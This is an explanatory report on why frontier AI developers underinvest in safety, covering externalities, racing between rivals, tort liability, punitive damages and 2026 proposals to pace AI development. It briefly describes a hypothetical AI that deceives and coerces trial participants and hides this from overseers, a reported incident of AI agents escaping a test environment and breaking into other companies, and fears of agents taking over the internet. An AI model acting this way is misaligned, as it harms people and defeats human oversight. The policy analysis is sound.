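# Why AI developers bear little of the harm their systems can cause, and what could correct their incentives

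## How the costs and benefits of AI safety are divided

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, which in late 2026 include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They have few legal duties so far when deciding how much money, computing power and time to spend on making harm from their models less likely or less severe. For example, they decide how long to test a model before release and whether to hold it back when a test goes badly. A developer makes this safety investment upfront, but the benefit is an accident or a crime that never happens, and many of the people it would have hurt have no dealings with the company. Economists, lawyers and the developers themselves disagree about whether this division of costs and benefits needs correcting and, if so, who should correct it.

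### Who gains and who carries the risk

A developer's shareholders collect the profit if its models succeed. If the models cause a disaster, limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls limited liability a privilege based on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will take care of the harm a company does to others. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

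Not all shareholders have a say in how much risk the company takes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as giving 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters to a single share held jointly by the founders. Khomyn points out in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that many savers also own parts of AI companies through index funds and pensions, without having chosen those companies. Employees have their wages and often shares at stake, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that technology company employees have also shown that they care a great deal about how their products affect society.

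Customers have a contract with the developer and can take their business elsewhere, but they lack information about safety. A buyer cannot inspect aviation software for safety, and Askell and colleagues expect the same to be true for buyers of complex AI models. Some customers are companies that build products on a frontier model, and costs can move between them and the developer. If a developer becomes liable for accidents, it might charge those companies more for access, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026).

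Third parties are people who neither build nor buy a product but can be harmed by it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Such a fault could also hurt pedestrians, who, unlike the people in the cars, had not chosen the vehicles. With AI, the third party may be a woman whose face someone has put into a faked intimate image, or a person whose private data has leaked. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the harm from a data leak as much worse for the individual than for the firm, and in a sense irreversible. People not yet born are also third parties, and they cannot sue or boycott anyone.

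Most countries develop few of the world's notable AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. If an AI model harms someone in Kenya or Chile, a foreign company probably built it under foreign law.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. The experts rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable each group is to 24 AI risks and how responsible it is for addressing them. For vulnerability, AI users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while developers of general-purpose models typically scored 3 or 4, mainly because of lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation. The gap in responsibility was wider, with developers scoring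 4 or 5 and the affected public 2 or 3. These ratings don't measure what share of a loss, in money, each group would bear, and the argument about incentives depends on that share.

### One developer and one safety measure

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the standard example. A mill fouls a river, and neither the mill nor its customers pay the people downstream. Harm from an AI system is also an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision to build or use it.

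Suppose a developer can buy a $20 million safety measure that cuts a new model's chance of causing a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost outsiders $10 billion and the developer $500 million in lost sales, legal bills and repairs. Cutting the chance by one percentage point is worth 1% of the loss. For everyone together, that is 1% of $10.5 billion, or $105 million, about five times the price of the measure. For the developer, it is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is less than the price, so the developer declines.

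A developer can pass up worthwhile safety measures without being reckless or badly informed. Let *d* be the amount by which a measure reduces the probability of an accident, *F* the developer's own loss from an accident and *O* the loss to outsiders. The measure benefits the developer and outsiders combined if it costs less than *d* × (*F* + *O*), but the developer gains from it only if it costs less than *d* × *F*. Measures that cost between those two amounts, $5 million and $105 million in this example, are worth having but go unbought.

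Internalising a cost means making the decision-maker bear it. A partial correction would be enough for the $20 million measure. If the developer stood to lose $2 billion in an accident, lowering the chance of one by a percentage point would be worth $20 million to it. A measure with the same effect that cost $90 million would also be worth buying for society, but the developer would have to face $9 billion of the loss to break even. A developer has reason to buy every measure that is worth its price only if it bears the full $10.5 billion.

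Courts can shift the cost of harm after it occurs, under two main standards. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, the general test for companies is whether they knew or should have known that their product was dangerous. Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. In the editorial's example, the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour has to pay even if the cage was well built.

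In the example, a court might well find it negligent to refuse a $20 million measure that prevents $105 million of expected loss, and a developer that foresaw such a ruling would buy the measure. But a 1% risk would remain, with an expected loss to outsiders of $100 million. If that harm occurred, the careful developer would owe nothing under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability would make it pay.

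Either standard needs a defendant. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), harm can be internalised only if someone can trace it to an actor. With AI that can be hard, because a developer, the company that built an application, the company that ran it and the user may all have contributed. The developer bears its own $500 million loss whether or not anyone can prove who caused it.

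The example assumes a company that cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a kind of worst case, since most other motives lead companies to take more care. The example also assumes that everyone knows the figures. In practice, nobody can measure a drop from 2% to 1% with confidence, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes.

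### What a rival adds

Now suppose the courts work perfectly and the developer pays the whole $10.5 billion if an accident happens. With no competitor, it buys the measure and comes out $85 million ahead. But suppose it has a rival with an identical model and the same choice. The measure takes three months to carry out, and a developer that releases three months before the other takes customers worth $150 million in profit. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither buying the measure.

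| | Rival buys the measure | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer buys the measure** | Developer +85, rival +85 | Developer −65, rival +150 |
| **Developer skips it** | Developer +150, rival −65 | Both 0 |

The developer does better by skipping whether the rival buys ($150 million against $85 million) or skips ($0 against −$65 million). The same is true for the rival, so both skip and each forgoes $85 million. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The $150 million cancels out in the total for everyone, because one company gains what the other loses. What customers lose by waiting three months does count, and if that loss were large enough, the delay would be a mistake.

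Rivals can race even when each bears all the harm it causes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. Each player's risk affected only that player, yet falling behind still drove players towards unsafe choices, though the analysis behind this finding was not preregistered.

Even a monopolist, with no one to race, would turn down the $20 million measure if it bore only $500 million of the loss. An agreement between the two rivals would not help the public here either. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every developer at once, would remove the $150 million prize for going first. But if each company saves only $5 million by spending $20 million, neither has a reason to include the measure in the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes the same gap in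 a formal model. The common rule in that model serves the developers' joint interest, and Gan notes that it differs from the best rule for society because it leaves out losses beyond the developers' own stakes.

Harm to outsiders and rivalry between developers are therefore separate problems, and solving one can leave the other in place, but they do interact. In the table, full liability fails because the prize for going first exceeds the measure's net value of $85 million. If the prize were $50 million, full liability would lead each developer to buy the measure whatever the other did. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation for why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure.

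Part of the danger also falls on the other developers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the share of the danger that one developer's speed imposes on the others. If there are three equal developers, each considers only a third of the danger it adds for the group. A rule in their joint interest would account for the danger to all three, but not for the harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise model firms that lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and they say that firms would find it easier to hold back together if they also counted society's losses.

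This pressure also appears outside the models. Anthropic told investors that it may delay a release for more testing and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). These effects correspond to the $20 million and $150 million in the example, but are given without figures.

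### Three answers, and where they part

The DT Next editorial argues that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, because liability laws already exist and have forced makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to change how they do business. It also suggests that legislatures could hold AI companies to a higher standard than current law does.

Others want rules that bind every developer before any harm occurs. The Common Dreams article argues for licensing and independent testing because nobody can pay compensation for an existential catastrophe. These positions can overlap. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, wants officials to enforce existing liability law now and Congress to add mandatory testing.

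The remaining answer relies on markets and voluntary commitments. Customers pay more for products they trust, accidents damage reputations, and developers can make promises to one another. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed safety commitments at the White House, with audits but no penalties. Some who favour this approach, or at least distrust government intervention, warn that intervention would mostly protect the dominant companies.

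Much of the disagreement is about the real size of quantities that the example made up. If a developer already stands to lose $2 billion in an accident instead of $500 million, market incentives alone would lead it to buy the $20 million measure. If the reward for going first is small compared with the harm, liability could also correct the incentives created by rivalry, provided that the company can pay and a court can trace the harm to it. If the reward is large, only a rule that also binds the rival would work. It then matters whether the regulator understands the risk well enough to avoid being too strict or too lax, whether the rule covers developers in other countries, and whether anyone can check compliance.

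## The case for making developers pay through liability

Tort law lets people sue over most kinds of harm other than a broken contract, from car crashes to defective products. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that it should be the main tool for governing advanced AI. He sees the core problem as an externality, for which the standard remedy is to make developers pay for the risks they create. A tax works better for some externalities, such as greenhouse gases, which are easy to measure even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks liability suits AI better. A tax would have no clear base, because it is hard to say how much danger one decision by a developer adds, but he expects victims to be able to trace many harms to a particular system and the companies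 behind it.

### Why Weil wants more than negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only standard that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and he thinks courts should mostly keep it. Weil thinks negligence misses much of the risk, because it requires only well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. A developer that followed every established practice would have little reason to look for better methods. Under strict liability, a new method that prevented accidents would save the developer money whether or not other developers used it.

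Weil also argues that negligence covers how carefully a company does something but not its decision to do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the distinction with a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for choosing it. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil applies similar reasoning to models whose dangerous behaviour science cannot yet predict or prevent. A court would find no reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

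Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by calling its model's misbehaviour unpredictable. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. His reply answers Weil's argument when the release itself was unreasonable, but it does not help people harmed by a release that a jury would find reasonable, such as victims of the 1% risk that remained after the developer bought the $20 million measure.

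Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to one such activity, blasting with dynamite. Weil adds that strict liability would be easier for courts to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

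Judges may not accept this. They rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify, and Ramakrishnan expects more and more companies to build models with dangerous capabilities. A legislature could remove these obstacles.

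Weil also favors liability because it does not require the government to know how to make a model safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and he expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. In a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he imagines a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance that deploying its model would cause human extinction. He wants that developer to wait six months for better tools for examining models, and to be as cautious as if it owned the world and could lose it. He does not object to safety rules, as long as the statute says they preserve the right to sue.

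But a developer that expects lawsuits also has a reason not to learn too much about its model's dangers, which is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on developers to find them. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's own safety tests can help plaintiffs prove that its model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Even under strict liability, plaintiffs have to prove that the model caused the harm. A developer might have to choose between publishing its model for anyone to download and keeping it on its own servers, where it can log what users do. Publishing carries more risk of misuse, but it also makes it harder for the victims of a cyberattack to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might hold the riskier choice against the developer, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes this deterrent.

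### Who should pay for a one-sided risk

A different argument for strict liability rests on fairness and would hold even if lawsuits never made anyone more careful. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, by the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), argues that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from a "nonreciprocal" risk, one greater than and different in kind from the risks they impose on the person who harmed them. A pilot endangers people on the ground, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the pilot should pay for damage on the ground without proof of carelessness. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot should have to pay for a collision only if negligent.

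Fletcher uses the principle to explain old cases that courts had justified on other grounds. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, water from a landowner's new reservoir broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay even though building the reservoir was lawful and the careless engineers were independent contractors. Fletcher thinks the case would have gone the other way in textile country, where mills and reservoirs were common and each owner put the others at similar risk.

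Fletcher contrasts this with a view on which victims must bear the losses from any risk whose benefits to society outweigh its harms. Much of the case for going easy on AI developers takes that form: the technology will cure diseases and make people richer, so some accidents are worth accepting. Fletcher holds that the benefits to society do not settle whether the injured person has a right to compensation.

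A frontier developer looks much like the pilot, because someone who loses their savings in an AI-assisted theft has done nothing that puts the developer in similar danger. Fletcher would excuse a defendant who could not have known of the risk, but a company that has warned its investors of catastrophic risks could hardly claim that excuse. The principle has less force between rival developers. If each endangers the others to about the same degree, they are more like the two planes, and none would have a claim against the others for the hazard externality that Gan describes.

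Fletcher's principle also covers only injuries that have happened, so it offers no reason to charge a developer for a catastrophe that did not occur. Ramakrishnan doubts that fairness should decide the matter. He thinks legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought are both deeply divided over when fairness favours strict liability. He adds that when the risks are gigantic, preventing harm and preserving benefits may matter more than fairness between one plaintiff and one defendant.

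### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Strict liability alone would not make developers pay for the largest harms. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which are meant to leave victims as well off as if the injury had never happened. If a model killed a million people, the developer would go bankrupt long before it compensated their families, and after human extinction there would be no court to sue in. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) attributes most of the expected harm from AI to scenarios like these.

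His solution is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. He would use them in smaller cases that can reach court but could easily have gone much worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

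A more general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, *S*, are

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer made its decision. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction compares how closely the plaintiff's injury and the average compensable harm are linked to the catastrophe. *EP* is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

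Suppose a developer deploys a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident with a single plaintiff. This is the only smaller accident the model could cause, so the last fraction equals 1. The expected compensable harm, *CT*, is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. If the accident happens, *CP* is $100 million, ten times *CT*, so the punitive damages are ten times *N*, or $10 billion. At deployment, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying that amount, so the expected punitive damages are $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

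The result depends on dividing by *expected* harm, but Weil is not consistent about this. He defines *CT* as expected harm, but later describes estimating it by working out how much harm the system actually did. Dividing by the actual harm in the example, $100 million, would make the award $1 billion. With a 10% chance of paying that, the developer would expect to pay for only a tenth of the danger. The clinical trial example has the same problem. An award of $2 billion is enough only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's stated goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as they expect to cause in harm, which requires dividing by expected harm.

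### Missing warnings and tiny probabilities

Courts can award punitive damages of this kind only after a smaller accident has happened. A developer might therefore prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the injury is linked to the catastrophic risk.

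A second possible accident added to the example shows how the weighting works. It also has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $100 million, but its elasticity is 0.2 instead of 1. The punitive damages would be about $8.3 billion for the first accident and $1.7 billion for the second. The expected total is still $1 billion, but most of it now comes from the accident more closely linked to the catastrophe. If juries keep to awards like these, the developer gains much more from preventing the first accident than the second, and the measures that prevent the first also make a catastrophe less likely.

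The weighting cannot help if smaller accidents hardly ever happen. If the developer in the single-accident example cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 1% without making the catastrophe any less likely, a jury that applied the formula correctly would award $100 billion, and the expected bill would stay at $1 billion. But if the developer cannot pay $100 billion, its expected bill falls. If it can rule out the accident entirely, it pays nothing, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if smaller accidents that could serve as warnings are unlikely, although he sees no strong reason to expect that.

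Juries would also have to estimate probabilities such as 1 in 10,000 for events that have never happened. Weil suggests that independent evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, how likely the model is to be capable of it and how likely it would be to do it if it could. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for *N*, since evaluators will not think of everything. He points out that regulators also need such estimates, at least implicitly, to decide how strict to be, and that they have to make them before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed.

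He also told Filan that juries need not be precise, as long as their errors are not systematically too high or too low. That condition is hard to meet, because errors that are equally likely in both directions can still raise the average award. In the example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would award $100 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award $1 billion. If juries were equally likely to make either mistake, the average award would be about $50 billion, five times the correct amount. Experts disagree enough about catastrophic risk for tenfold errors to be plausible.

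Current law would block most awards of this kind. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in cases of AI harm. Courts have also held that the US Constitution's due process guarantee limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. Punitive damages are 100 times compensation in the $10 billion example and 200 times in the clinical trial, though Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples. He says state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but neither can set aside a constitutional limit.

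### Whether tort law should come first

Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had called tort law's role "important, albeit subsidiary". They would choose regulation if forced to pick one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. They argue that courts can judge each case on its facts instead of trying to keep a rulebook up to date, that an industry will find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and that damages give companies another reason to obey safety rules.

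Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt liability for reasons beyond the size of the largest harms. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Election interference can do great damage without injuring anyone in a way a court would recognise. Tort cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. They also worry that liability depends on each company's own view of the risk, so the most overconfident developer will be the keenest to deploy.

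Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance to avoid the delay, because a company changes its behaviour when it expects to pay. He proposes compulsory insurance to counter overconfidence, since an insurer would have its own reasons for caution. He accepts that tort law cannot deal with election interference or with some effects of competition. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the pressure by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would make Meta pay. Weil therefore treats liability as central to addressing harm to outsiders but only part of the answer to racing between developers. He allows that racing may need other remedies, such as international agreements or exemptions from antitrust law.

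The most developed dispute is over innovation. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) disputes Frazier's views in *The Case for AI Liability*. Weil's general answer is that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits, and that the government can subsidise any benefits that go to outsiders.

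Ramakrishnan argues that a subsidy would not affect many of the decisions that matter. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. A general subsidy would not change that, because the developer would receive it however often the model refused. This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but a weaker one to a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could clearly identify such capabilities, since the ability to find flaws in software, for instance, helps defenders as well as attackers.

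Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more than they did in 2024. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil that February still describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance". Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 for building on tort law, because detailed regulation might be premature before dangerous capabilities had emerged. He now says those capabilities are emerging and regulation is urgent. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check their work before anyone is harmed.

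## The case for rules that bind every developer

A mandatory safety test or a limit on training applies before a model has harmed anyone. Supporters of such rules don't want to leave the problem to the courts, mainly because some harm from AI could be impossible to undo or pay for, and because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers endorsed the second reason in 2026.

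### When payment comes too late

Liability deters a developer only from harm it expects to pay for. The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to cover catastrophic risk as well, but they depend on a smaller accident reaching court before a catastrophe happens.

Askell and colleagues warn against leaving customers to learn which AI systems are unsafe by watching them fail, because everyone is exposed in the meantime and some failures may be irreversible. They expect this danger to grow as people rely on more capable systems in more areas, including critical ones such as power grids. AI systems can also act faster than people can respond, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes.

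Askell and colleagues' strongest case against relying on liability involves a sudden leap in capability. Suppose a company built a system more than ten years ahead of today's tools for attacking and defending computers. It could use the system to undermine competitors or seize resources, whatever its customers thought. If the system caused an accident, the company would pay damages only if the accident was not catastrophic, the law had kept up with the technology and a court could enforce its judgment. Askell and colleagues think industry rules or international oversight may work better then. They add that fast but steady progress could create the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI.

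### Why no developer wants to slow down first

Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They end up in roughly the same positions, but with riskier systems. This harms the public as well as the companies, unlike a price war, which is also a collective action problem for the companies but gives their customers lower prices.

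The argument depends on the first company to reach the market having an advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that it may not have one. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, thinks the advantage is real for frontier developers, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

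Askell and colleagues express the choice as a formula. Let *p* be the chance, in one company's estimate, that its rival will take care. The company gains *a* if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if only the rival does and *d* if neither does. It should take care if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

In the earlier example of two rivals that pay for all the harm they cause, *a* was $85 million, *b* was a loss of $65 million, *c* was $150 million and *d* was zero. With those figures, skipping the safety measure is worth $65 million more than buying it at every value of *p*, so each rival would do better to skip it even if it trusted the other completely.

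Five factors make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the formula. The first is high trust, which means a higher *p*. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-level access. The evaluators can check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, so rivals don't have to rely on the company's own claims.

Developers are also more likely to cooperate when the gain from cooperating, *a*, is larger. Askell and colleagues call this shared upside. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. A developer that believes this expects to gain more from a joint slowdown.

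A company with low exposure loses less by being the only careful one, which raises *b*. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A leader that trusted this promise could spend more time on safety. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework limits OpenAI's own exposure. According to Rodriguez, it allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI would then lose less to a careless rival, but the rival's release could lower OpenAI's standards too.

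The fourth factor, low advantage, means that the gain *c* from exploiting a careful rival is smaller. This gain tends to be large when the leading developers are close together, since a company can lose its lead through a short delay. If a government could block untested models, a developer would gain little by skipping the tests.

Finally, everyone has more reason to cooperate when the outcome of nobody taking care, *d*, is worse, which Askell and colleagues call shared downside. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants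 every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

The factors work together. Suppose a company that alone skips the measure now loses $130 million through damage to its reputation, and none of that money goes to its rival. That reduces *c* from $150 million to $20 million. A company should then buy the measure if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so trust now affects the decision, which it didn't before.

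A binding rule can work without trust. In the original example, a $70 million fine for skipping the measure would reduce *c* to $80 million and *d* to a loss of $70 million. A company would then do better to buy the measure, whatever its rival did. The fine has to be larger if companies can hide what they do. If the regulator caught only half of the companies that skipped the measure, the fine would have to exceed $130 million.

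Companies can also enforce rules on one another. Askell and colleagues mention two American examples, an organisation that inspects nuclear power plants and a chemical industry programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

### What advocates asked for in 2026

Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these laws were no longer enough. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

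Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration. He proposed that a qualified third party, either a public agency or a government-approved private organisation, test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wanted legal protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

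These rules would set a minimum standard for release, but developers could still race to build more capable models. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, addressed the speed of development. Pacing means slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures a few days later.

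All the signatories worked at frontier AI companies. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI also supported the effort as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

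The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. According to Axios, they said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any developer from stepping back alone.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter's request depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The signatories are well placed to judge the first claim, but their jobs give them less insight into the third, which also depends on how governments would use the option.

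In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without stopping training or technical progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had then. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step raises antitrust questions, and the third depends on agreements between states.

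Dario Amodei considered regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it would also cover the unwilling ones, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The article itself contends that such rules would protect large companies like Anthropic from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reported that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

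On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would also set capability thresholds that developers could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be.

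Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, argues that the US government could already require domestic companies to slow down and could set up the system quickly.

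Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. These delays show that a leading developer can slow down briefly on its own. The case for a rule that binds every developer is stronger for the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei has in mind.

In passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls for regulation and liability together, "not either alone", and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he would hold companies liable for failing to take reasonable care, which is the negligence standard that Weil considers too weak.

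### Taxes before and after harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares charges for harm with rules that apply before release. It models one developer and a population of *N* households. The developer chooses how innovative to make its AI system, and more innovative systems have less certain effects. It can test the system on a small group before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

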